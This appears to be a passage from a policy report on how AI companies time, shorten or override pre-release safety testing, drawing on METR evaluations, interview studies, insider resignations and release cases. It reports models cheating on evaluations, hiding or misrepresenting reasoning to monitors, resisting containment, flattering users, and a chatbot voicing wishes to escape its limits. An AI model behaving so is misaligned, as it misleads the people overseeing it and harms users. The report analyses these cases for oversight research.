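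Extra staff and automation save less time on steps that depend on earlier ones. Two outside groups spent two weeks attacking the connections between ChatGPT and services such as email. They reported 47 findings, ten of them notable. OpenAI fixed some of the weaknesses before release and planned further work on the rest. A tester can't check a fix until an engineer has made it. Developers also need time to answer questions, as OpenAI did for five days in November, and biologists need time to finish an experiment.

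Automation does not address the complaint about biological weapons, because the Financial Times' sources said that OpenAI had skipped a kind of test, not that it had rushed one. By August 2025, OpenAI was using custom training, among other methods, to produce a "helpful-only" version of GPT-5. This removes refusals, but it does not necessarily teach the model anything new about biology, as training on specialist data might. According to OpenAI's system card, METR believes that evaluators will need much more rigorous methods as models approach dangerous levels of ability, perhaps including stronger training to draw out those abilities.

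### What access buys, and what it costs evaluators

SecureBio, a group that tests models' knowledge of biology, compared an unreleased checkpoint with other models on human pathology and molecular biology. Two of the models, Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, complicated the comparison by refusing to answer between 35 and 90 percent of the questions. SecureBio corrected for the refusals but couldn't know what the models would have answered.

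A cap on how fast testers can use a model can make a long testing window no more useful than a short one. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt. If all 385 attempts had used the full allowance, they would have used 12.3 billion tokens, which would take about eight and a half days at an assumed cap of a million tokens a minute. If METR had shared that cap equally with two other evaluators, its attempts would have taken nearly four weeks. METR saw little improvement beyond 5 million tokens per attempt, so a lower allowance could have saved most of that time, but METR needed the larger runs to find that out.

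In July 2026, testers complained to Axios about short testing windows and shared, capped access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed these problems and the rising cost of benchmarks to the fact that outside testing is voluntary. Companies choose whether to share an unreleased model, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". An evaluator who demands another week or publishes a harsh report may not get the next model.

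METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, which removes one of the incentives that corrupted the pollution auditors in Gujarat. But it takes free access and tokens from developers, and its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff. Both sides informally understood that the review was for confidential information, and METR made no changes to its conclusions or tone. OpenAI could still have blocked conclusions that relied on information it had not made public. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluations as robust formal oversight.

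OpenAI let METR publish its unflattering findings about Sol's cheating, so requiring a developer's approval does not necessarily lead to censorship. Depending on developers is more likely to affect what evaluators ask for and how hard they push for it, which outsiders cannot see in a finished report.

Governments can be in a similar position. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 includes evaluations by the British and American institutes and two private organisations, Irregular and Apollo Research. But when a problem appeared in the model's safeguards, OpenAI fixed it and relied on its own outside red teamers to confirm that the final configuration blocked all the serious cyber attacks they had verified. According to Transformer, the UK institute could not test that configuration properly. The fix may well have worked, but the timing meant that the public had to rely on OpenAI's account.

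### Testing during training

Some evaluators think the weeks before release are the wrong time to test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued in comments quoted by Axios that a clever model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, happened during testing. A developer's staff may also use a new model for months before customers do, and a thief could steal it during that time.

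METR made a similar point about GPT-5, according to OpenAI's system card. If METR had found that the model could greatly speed up AI research or copy itself across the internet, the best time to add safeguards would have passed before METR received access. OpenAI's safety policy, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, requires safeguards during development for abilities it classes as critical, whether or not the company plans a release. Tests that start just before launch are too late to show whether a model needed those safeguards during development.

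METR's partial solution is to assess both the current model and the models that might follow it. In November 2025, it estimated from past progress that OpenAI's models would reach a time horizon of at most 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, which it rounded up to a cautious limit of 20 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested two months after that date, was below the limit if cheating counts as failure and far above it under the other two ways of counting. The forecast gave METR some extra time, but nobody can say with confidence whether the margin was wide enough.

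Outside reviews can also be separate from any launch. On March 12, METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's February 11 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, after seeing an unredacted version and a revised draft. On May 8, it published a review of the section on automated research in another of Anthropic's February risk reports. Neither review had to fit into the days before a release. METR also ran two longer exercises in 2026, from February to March and from August to October, and now proposes regular public evidence on how developers use AI internally.

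If such arrangements spread, the length of the testing window will become a poor measure of how much testing a model gets. An evaluator who has followed a model through training might need only two days with the final version to check that nothing has changed, while two weeks may be too short for someone new to the model. A fair comparison would have to account for any earlier access and how much training took place after it.

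A longer testing window cannot reveal every kind of harm. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that emotional dependence on a chatbot and the loss of skills build up over months of use, so fixed sets of test questions cannot detect them. The paper has no data of its own on testing time, and a long trial with volunteers could catch some of these effects before release. But at the current pace of releases, the model would be out of date before the trial ended. OpenAI measured one such behaviour, GPT-5's tendency to flatter, partly in early trials with real users. This gives better data but exposes some people to the fault being measured.

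### Releases without a system card

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25, 2025, and published its model card, a shorter form of system card, about three weeks later. A Google product head told TechCrunch that the company had tested the model for safety, but considered the release experimental and planned to publish a card when the model became generally available. The public could already use the model, so calling it experimental made little difference to the risk.

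xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, without a card, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the omission publicly. The card that xAI eventually published is dated August 20, six weeks after the launch. OpenAI was not consistent either. It never issued a system card for GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, on the grounds that the model was not at the frontier. Its card for GPT-4o came out nearly three months after that model's launch in May 2024.

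A company can publish a card late without having skipped any tests. It may have finished them in time and been slow to write them up, or released the model while some were still running. Few cards give dates for individual tests, so outsiders usually cannot tell which happened.

More recent cards have tended to arrive on time but vary in how much they contain. In his review of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, Mowshowitz contrasted Anthropic's 150 pages with Google's brief overview for Gemini 3 Pro, and complained that both companies described some tests without giving the results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared on the day of release, September 3. Six days later, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

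Companies also add tests to old cards. In April 2026, more than eight months after releasing GPT-5, OpenAI added a section to the model's card about how well monitors can follow its reasoning. One method in the section comes from a 2026 paper, so OpenAI cannot have used the published version before launch. The addition is useful to researchers, but anyone who counts the tests in the current card will overestimate how many OpenAI ran before release.

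### The European standard for adequate resources

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter calls for evaluation teams to have adequate resources, including staff, computing power and access to the model. Developers have a lot of room to decide what counts as "adequate", and a company in a hurry will presumably settle for less.

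Discussions of the Code sometimes give 20 business days as an example of adequate testing time. Because the Code is voluntary, this number can be guidance but not a legal minimum. METR had 10 business days with Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, about 15 with GPT-5, and nine weekdays with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

None of these shortfalls would necessarily breach a 20-day standard, because a developer's own evaluators can start long before outsiders do. To judge whether the time was adequate, a regulator would need a log like METR's for every team, showing when the team received each checkpoint, learned which one was final and heard about any bugs. The nine weekdays for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would look acceptable from the start and end dates alone, but much less so if the regulator knew that the bug notice came on the seventh.

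## What employees and practitioners report

METR's timeline shows when the testers of one model received each checkpoint. It doesn't show who chose the launch date or how managers treated people who wanted to move it, but employees often know. Researchers have interviewed employees since 2019, mostly about checks for bias and other social harms in ordinary AI products. More recently, staff of frontier companies have criticised their employers publicly or through journalists.

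### Interviews from 2019 to 2023

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations in late 2019. All of them did some work on "responsible AI", which covers the fairness, accountability and social effects of AI products. The researchers found the interviewees through contacts and referrals, and 21 of the 26 were in the United States.

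Ali, Christin and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals and interviewed 25 for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). Most worked on AI ethics or had done so, typically at large technology and consulting firms. Four of the interviewees worked in machine learning without focusing on ethics, and the researchers included them to learn how colleagues viewed ethics workers.

*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) examines software engineers' ethical concerns and what they felt able to do about them. It draws on a survey of 115 people and interviews with 21, on five continents, including staff of non-profits, contractors and firms outside the technology industry. Even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve their concerns.

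These studies are partly out of date. The interviews took place before developers began publishing safety policies in late 2023, and the ethics workers talked much more about unfair algorithms than about pathogens or hacking.

### How a launch date beats an objection

In the accounts that Ali and colleagues collected, executives set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations. Product teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model. A reviewer who found a serious problem then had to ask for a delay. One interviewee remembered her colleagues as friendly but hurried: "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Reviews at the design stage went better because the team could still change its plans.

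Early reviews would help less with frontier models. At the design stage, a team can discuss what data to use, but nobody can test a model's answers about viruses until its developer has trained it. Some of the most important tests therefore have to come near the end of development, when developers least want a delay.

Checks without a budget depend on volunteers. Of the 26 people in the study by Rakova and colleagues, 11 did their responsible-AI work on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to go into use. Some volunteers then had trouble getting credit for the work in their performance reviews. (Even in a random sample, 11 out of 26 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 26 to 61 percent, and this sample was not random.)

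Ethics workers with official roles could also lack funding. A fairness test might require new data, new labels or just staff time, and they sometimes had to persuade the product team, whose launch the test might delay, to pay for it.

Companies also rewarded staff for shipping products. Interviewees most often told Rakova and colleagues that their employers judged them on work that brought in revenue. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement told Ali and colleagues that his team could slow a product down to reduce harm only if it showed that the company would lose more money by doing nothing. He did not think he had ever seen evidence strong enough to show this.

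This standard puts the burden of proof on whoever objects. A tester who sees a 10 percent chance of a costly accident cannot prove that it will happen, even if the expected loss is much larger than the cost of a delay.

Some ethics workers got around the problem by talking about quality. One said she rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and offered to help them make a better product instead. That approach is less useful for preventing harm to people who aren't customers.

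Most ethics workers had no power to stop a launch. A former engineer told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice president would back the ethics team if it was holding up a product. Another interviewee left his company because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel launches, without any protection if they resented it. Rakova and colleagues also ran a conference workshop, where several of the 13 small groups asked for a veto that no other consideration could override.

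Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80 percent of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that nobody implemented. This figure can overstate the problem, because it would count an auditor who had only one recommendation rejected, and some recommendations may have been bad.

Frequent reorganisations made it harder for ethics workers to persuade others. Those without formal authority relied on personal relationships, which a reorganisation could suddenly end. One intern had three managers in three months and could not find out what colleagues had already tried. OpenAI's repeated changes to its safety teams may have had a similar effect, whatever their purpose.

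Profit did not override ethics in every case the interviewees described. Many product staff welcomed the ethics workers, and one interviewee found that his suggestions did not make models less accurate, although engineers had feared they would. A few organisations in the earlier study already had review boards and ways to raise concerns with management.

A director at one large company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed the company's fairness team because launches went through their own reviews. The researchers add that academics had repeatedly criticised the company's algorithms for racial bias. The launch reviews may not have covered such bias.

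### Research from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies only partly support the idea that these problems persist. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) draws on interviews with 26 practitioners in 23 countries. Its conclusions include a need for agreed definitions of fairness, suitable measures and formal processes. Engineers had raised much the same problem with the ethics workers in Ali's study when they asked whether a model should score 80 or 85 percent on a fairness test and got no clear answer.

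*Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) reports a survey of 217 software practitioners on what influences the priority given to ethics and how far they can reduce the harms they see. Both studies cover a wide range of software, so they are a poor guide to a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, where a few hundred people may decide how to test a model that millions will use.

The leading developers have also changed since the older interviews. For example, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision about how risky a model is, which is more authority than most of the earlier ethics workers had. The important question now is whether people with such authority use it when a launch is at stake.

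*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Frimpong uses "ethics suppression" to mean formal oversight that has little effect on decisions. For example, reviewers may be unable to challenge a decision or have too little time to examine it, or responsibility may be spread over so many departments that nobody can act. Ethics suppression differs from ethics washing, in which a company adopts ethical language mainly for show.

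Frimpong finds that ethics structures at all four companies were easy to see but had limited authority over strategic decisions. This matches the older interviews. But the evidence is public material, such as company policies, executives' statements and press reports, and one researcher did all the coding. Frimpong acknowledges both limits and presents the work as a way to develop a theory.

The choice of companies is a bigger problem. Frimpong selected only firms that faced strong competition and already had a documented controversy or dispute. This excluded any company whose reviewers won their arguments without a documented controversy or dispute. The study also has no firm under weak competitive pressure for comparison, so it cannot show that competition caused the outcomes it reports.

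Frimpong found less visible conflict at Microsoft than at Google or OpenAI, but still concludes that the company illustrates the danger, because even mature oversight is exposed to commercial pressure. That may be true, but a theory that fits both the presence and the absence of conflict is hard for any case to contradict, so these cases are only a weak test of it.

Some of the sourcing is also weak. For concerns about misuse of Meta's open models, Frimpong cites a company document and a work from 2018, about five years before Meta released its first Llama model. The paper is more useful as a list of things to look for than as evidence that they happened.

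### The panel of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a three-round Delphi survey, in which experts answer the same questions repeatedly and see one another's anonymous answers between rounds. The survey ran from September to November 2025 and covered 24 risks, including "competitive dynamics", a race that makes developers or states more likely to release unsafe systems.

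The experts rated the severity of competitive dynamics at an average of 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, tied for the highest with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They estimated a 16.6 percent chance that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are, and a 7 percent chance with practical and affordable countermeasures.

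This survey counted either more than a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses as a catastrophe. One respondent, writing about unemployment, pointed out that a million software engineers each losing a year's pay of $100,000 would reach the financial threshold.

Far fewer than 272 experts produced the 16.6 percent average. Experts rated severity only for risks they claimed to know about, and just 68 claimed expertise in competitive dynamics. An average can also hide a lot of disagreement. This one would be nearly the same if half the group had said 3 percent and the other half 30, and the researchers report sharp differences over the chance of catastrophe.

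When all the experts named their three greatest concerns, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices. The experts who study it may understand it better than the others, but they may also have chosen to study it because it already worried them.

Few respondents could have watched a release decision, since only nine of the 227 who gave their type of employer worked at a frontier AI company. One expert predicted that companies would release models even when they knew internally that serious harm was likely. The expert supported this with a comparison to car makers and chemical companies, which is a reasonable argument from history but not an observation of an AI company.

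Expert opinion can show that many informed people take a risk seriously and broadly agree on how it would arise, but not that a particular company dropped a test. The agreement is also weaker evidence than it would be if the experts had not seen each other's answers. The researchers warn that domain experts often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting do.

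### Resignations and warnings from inside

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, left in May 2024 after disagreeing with its leadership over safety. He said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* repeated the phrase a year later.

Leike's account is credible in some respects because he spoke under his own name and resigned from a senior job. His complaint about too little computing power also fits what Fortune's sources said about the 20 percent pledge. But he led long-term research, so he was better placed to judge the resources for that work than the testing of the next product. Altman conceded part of the criticism in his reply but did not say which part.

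Windows Central treats the Financial Times's 2025 report on shorter testing as apparent confirmation of Leike's view. The two accounts raise similar concerns, but Leike's is about long-term research and the report's is about product testing. A company could underfund its long-term research and still test its products well, or do the opposite.

Two more people left in the autumn of 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), one of them, the researcher Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Coxon presumably had less direct knowledge of OpenAI, so the criticism of Anthropic deserves more weight.

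David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October. According to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026), he called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Robinson may be the most useful of these witnesses, because whoever writes a safety report has to collect results from many teams against a deadline. However, his judgment of the culture would be stronger evidence about testing if it came with the name of a model and a test that OpenAI had cut short.

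The broadest account is *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a November 24 Axios report on internal debates at both companies, based on more than two dozen anonymous sources. Many employees no longer believed that the public could safely be given access to the most powerful unreleased models. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

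The sources said these models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. They also said the most advanced ones had hidden their reasoning or misrepresented it to the people monitoring them. If this is true, a longer testing window would help only up to a point, because testers would also need methods that the models could not fool.

Researchers and employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. These fears were about future decisions, not reports that an executive had already released a model against testers' advice. The companies were still holding back the models in question.

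OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said keeping a model internal does not make it safe, that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. The delay is the most informative part of the two replies because outsiders can compare it with what the company does next.

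Some staff spoke anonymously, but Anthropic's alignment lead had posted publicly in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe, quoting an essay by Amodei, the company's chief executive. Employees are harder to dismiss as a disgruntled minority when their chief executive shares their worry, though they can still disagree with him about whether the company is doing enough about it.

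### How much weight insiders deserve

Insiders see arguments that never appear in a system card. They know whether a manager read a warning and whether the company changed a launch date because of it. An outside evaluator with ten days of access will rarely learn either.

But people who speak out are not a typical sample. If OpenAI and Anthropic had 6,000 employees between them (an assumed figure), two dozen critics would be 0.4 percent of the staff, and even a company with excellent testing could have that many. The relevant comparison is with the much smaller number of employees who know the unreleased models well, which Mills does not give.

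Employees' silence is just as hard to interpret. Many of the people Ali and colleagues approached declined to take part, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Others took part but refused to be recorded. Satisfied employees also have little reason to call a journalist. Published accounts therefore miss some complaints and some praise, and nobody can say which way they lean overall.

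Anonymity protects sources' jobs, but it also makes it hard to tell how many different people gave these accounts. The half-dozen people who spoke to Fortune about Superalignment knew the same team as Leike, so their accounts and his are not fully independent. Both interview studies relied partly on referrals within a small profession, so the same person could appear in both. Frimpong's evidence on OpenAI includes press coverage of staff departures, so it adds no new witness.

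The best-supported complaint is that companies set launch dates before reviewers have finished. Ethics workers at large technology companies described this in a 2023 study. A source later said that OpenAI had planned GPT-4o's launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Testers who spoke to the Financial Times in 2025 complained of similar haste. These accounts concern different years and kinds of review. OpenAI says its faster testing was still thorough enough.

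There is good evidence that safety staff lacked the power to stop releases of ordinary AI products before 2023, but the evidence is weaker for frontier models. Developers now have written policies and named officials, and public accounts seldom describe what happened when one of those officials objected.

Insiders' accounts are least reliable about motives. Most of the people in these studies and news reports did not make the release decisions, so they inferred the reasons from deadlines, refused requests and what managers told them. A tester who is told only the launch date cannot tell whether an executive launched on time for revenue or sincerely believed that the remaining tests would find nothing.

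## Releases in which testing was shortened or overruled

A few releases have fuller evidence than employees' accounts, such as a company's review of its own mistake, an official investigation or leaked messages. This evidence can show which check the company had planned, who set it aside and what happened next.

In the table, a fact is "documented" if the company or an official investigator has stated it, "reported" if it comes from journalists' sources, and "alleged" if it comes from one side in a lawsuit.

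| Case | Check or warning | Commercial reason | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing chatbot, 2022 to 2023 | No safety board approval for a trial in India; OpenAI's warnings before launch | Rivalry with Google in search | Reported; Microsoft later confirmed the missing approval |
| GPT-4o launch, May 2024 | One week for tests of catastrophic risks | Launching a day before Google's event | Short tests reported, reason alleged |
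| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Expert testers' unease about the model | Good results in user trials | Documented |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Employees' request for more time | Google's Gemini 3 | Reported |
| OpenAI's tests of new models, 2026 | Employees' request for better monitoring | Keeping to release dates | Reported |
| Uber test car, 2018 | One safety driver instead of two; emergency braking switched off | A demonstration for the chief executive | Safety failings documented, reason reported |

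### Microsoft's Bing chatbot

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before their first release. Microsoft says the board's procedures date from 2021 and that GPT-4 was one of the models that went through them.

In 2022 Microsoft quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that some of his colleagues believed it contained GPT-4, which was then unreleased. He had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. He also said that the board later learned of Bing's strange behaviour towards users and did nothing to stop a wider launch. In the same story, a Microsoft spokesman denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. Microsoft soon acknowledged that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 there without the board's approval.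 Who decided to go ahead does not appear to be public.

The trial exposed the fault. Fortune (2023) found that a user in India had complained about the chatbot, known internally as Sydney, in November 2022, about three months before Microsoft launched the new Bing to a limited group of users. When Semafor asked about the early complaints, Microsoft did not mention GPT-4 and replied that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models", and had learned from it.

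OpenAI had also warned Microsoft before the launch, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Digital Trends summarised. OpenAI had its own commercial interest, since the two companies were selling similar products to some of the same customers, but its warnings turned out to be right.

Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot on February 7, 2023, the day after Google announced a rival called Bard. Microsoft told investors that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion a year in revenue. Two months later, The New York Times published part of an email from Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive. He wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to worry about things the company could fix later, and that whoever introduced a product first would win in the long run. Schillace was describing a first-mover advantage, but this was one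 executive's view of AI products in general and does not prove why Microsoft launched the chatbot on that day.

Within days, the chatbot had declared its love for the Times columnist Kevin Roose and produced messages about wanting to escape its limits as a search engine. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* explains that Microsoft responded by capping conversations at five turns, because the trouble tended to appear in long ones. Microsoft later relaxed the cap gradually. The harm was mostly embarrassment. Launching to a limited group is a reasonable way to find such faults, but Microsoft had already run a limited trial and received the complaint, so the second group of users mostly rediscovered what the first had found.

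### A week of tests for GPT-4o

GPT-4o, released on May 13, 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a safety policy under which staff test new models for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. If risks seemed high enough, the policy called for evaluators with doctorates in biology and for outside auditors.

That July, the Washington Post reported that testers had compressed these evaluations into one week to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders (the story is available from the Sun Journal). Its three main sources said members of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry. The company had sent invitations to the launch party before the tests began.

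A member of the preparedness team, speaking anonymously for OpenAI, confirmed that the team had a single week for testing. He called the timing "squeezed" but said the team had completed its tests. By his account, the team prepared for the short schedule by holding rehearsals in the weeks before it received the model and booking human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results for OpenAI's leaders, that there would be little time to study them.

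In April he had agreed on a fallback with the company's leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was sensible because it let the testers report bad news without forcing OpenAI to cancel the event, but it didn't protect against faults that a hurried team missed.

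According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside red teamers began testing successive versions of the model in early March, about ten weeks before launch, and were still testing in late June, about six weeks after it. The popular claim that GPT-4o had only a week of safety testing is therefore wrong. Some of the later testing may have concerned audio and video features that OpenAI had held back.

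Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass the catastrophic-risk tests, and it did. OpenAI's spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners, conceded that the launch had been stressful, and said OpenAI would allow more time in future. Nine months later, testers told the Financial Times that they were being given only days for testing.

### The claims in Raine v. OpenAI

The launch became the subject of a lawsuit in August 2025, when Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. He had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the case would be about whether the company rushed a dangerous product to market "to try to win the AI race".

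In their *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines allege that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but that Altman moved the launch to May 13 after learning that Google would present its new Gemini model on May 14. They also allege that he personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time for red teaming. If this is true, it shows who made the decision and why, which the Post's report left open.

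The lawyers cite press reports for the claim that OpenAI compressed "months" of planned testing into a week. The Post reported the one-week testing period but not how long the tests would otherwise have taken, and its story mentions neither Google's event nor an order from Altman. Other plaintiffs have since made the same claim, for example in the *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), which quotes the same remark about the party. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 more complaints against the company, eight of them from state attorneys general. Additional lawsuits strengthen the account of May 2024 only if one of them brings a new witness or document.

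The tests that OpenAI hurried, under the Preparedness Framework, also dealt with weapons, hacking and similar dangers, not the kind of harm in the lawsuit. A month of those tests would probably have revealed nothing about how the model treats a distressed teenager over hundreds of conversations.

The Raines' lawyers have a better argument about the kind of test OpenAI used. In one self-harm category, GPT-4o scored 100 percent on single prompts but 73.5 percent on conversations of several turns. Both scores come from the GPT-5 system card, published 15 months after GPT-4o's launch, so they are only indirect evidence of what OpenAI ran in May 2024. The multi-turn test may also have been harder in other ways. Still, people have long conversations with chatbots, and OpenAI admitted on the day the Raines sued that its safeguards can become less reliable in them.

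The family also alleges that five days before the launch, OpenAI deliberately replaced a rule that the model should refuse to discuss self-harm with an instruction to stay in the conversation and be supportive. In the amended complaint, their lawyers call this change the real problem and OpenAI's talk of long conversations a distraction. If OpenAI intended the behaviour, longer testing would have prevented it only if testers had shown how badly the new rule worked and managers had then listened.

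OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's suicide. In a November 2025 court filing, it said that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release, according to the news report *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. It also invoked Section 230, an American law that shields online platforms from many lawsuits. Its lawyers argued that Adam had broken the terms of use and worked around the safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to support more than 100 times, The Decoder reported. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI added that the family had quoted selectively from his chats.

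The two sides' statements about testing are hard to compare because neither comes with the test records. The useful evidence would be a dated list of the mental health tests and any messages about moving the launch date. Unlike a journalist or outside evaluator, a court can order a company to hand these over.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-documented misjudgement was releasing an update to GPT-4o, which it finished rolling out on April 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew it within days and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

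The sycophancy came from the last stage of training, in which reward signals score the model's answers and the model becomes more likely to write answers that score well. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

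The company then put the update through its usual checks:

- Automated tests measured mathematics, programming, personality and general usefulness.
- Experts talked to the model at length to judge how it behaved. Staff called these sessions "vibe checks".
- Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, looked mainly for harm by malicious users, along with answers on subjects such as suicide and health.
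- In an A/B test, a small share of users received the new version, and OpenAI compared their ratings and habits with those of other users.

The automated results were good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off. They did not call the problem sycophancy, and several were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although it had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems.

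OpenAI says it had to choose between holding back an update with good scores because of a few experts' impressions and launching it. It launched because of the positive signals from users, and now calls that "the wrong call". The programmer and blogger Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and user trials overrule the experts.

As far as the review shows, nobody shortened a test, and OpenAI mentions no deadline or rival. Commercial pressure affected the choice of measures. Ratings and usage show whether people enjoy a product and come back to it, which a company selling subscriptions needs to know. A New York Times investigation in November 2025 reported that people who tried the new version were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. OpenAI may have sincerely believed the ratings showed that the update helped people. But even when nobody mentions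 money, a company will tend to give more weight to a measure that rises with sales than to a tester's impression.

A longer or larger user trial would not have helped either, because the fault itself raised the ratings. If flattery increased the share of thumbs-up ratings from 70 to 72 percent, for example, the difference would be inconclusive with 1,000 ratings for each version, because it is about the size of the random error. With 10,000 it would be three times the random error, and the company would be much more confident that the worse model was better.

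OpenAI watched early reactions for two days after the launch, then changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had roughly 500 million weekly users at the time, so a few days of bad advice reached many people, though no one has counted how many it harmed.

OpenAI repaired the fault quickly, which is a fair argument for releasing first and correcting later, at least for faults that users notice and complain about. The company had not expected the update to make much difference and had not announced it, so users had to work out for themselves that the model had changed.

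OpenAI first explained, in a statement copied on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback "in this update". The Raines' lawyers quote another sentence from that statement as an admission about GPT-4o in general. Adam Raine died on April 11, two weeks before the update, so the updated version cannot have contributed to his death. An earlier version may have had a milder form of the same fault, but the statement does not establish that.

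OpenAI promised to treat personality problems, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when it can't measure them precisely and user trials look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to experts' impressions, and let volunteers try some models early. It kept at least part of this promise, since the GPT-5 system card reports tests for sycophancy. It is harder for outsiders to check whether OpenAI obeys qualitative warnings, because they would have to know that someone had given one.

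### "Code red" and GPT-5.2

Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025, to very good reviews. About two weeks later, Altman told staff in a memo that OpenAI was in a "code red", according to The Wall Street Journal and The Information. The company would put off other projects, including advertising and shopping tools, to concentrate on improving ChatGPT.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. It came 29 days after GPT-5.1, which had come 97 days after GPT-5. The Journal reported that some employees had asked to postpone GPT-5.2 and that executives overruled them.

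The evidence suggests but does not establish that a rival's release shortened the testing of GPT-5.2. According to the Journal, the employees wanted more time to improve the model, which might have meant more safety testing or just better programming skills. OpenAI published a system card on the day of release, and nobody has named a test that the company skipped. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, told reporters that GPT-5.2 had been in development for many months, and that the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason for its date. That is plausible, because a developer can't train and test a new model from scratch in ten days. But OpenAI might still have waited until January to launch the model if Google had done worse.

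More worryingly, the Journal reported that Altman's memo called for "better use of user signals" to improve ChatGPT. The newspaper understood this to include the one-click feedback that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. OpenAI was by then testing for sycophancy, so it was better placed to catch the fault than in April. But it was returning to a risky training method because of competition, which made the new tests more important at a time when the company wanted to move fast.

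### A request for monitoring in 2026

In late 2025 or early 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives because they worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models while testing them. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures as a result. The New York Times, which saw the messages, published the story in September 2026, and it also appeared in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The story dates the emails only to "months before" the incident that made them newsworthy.

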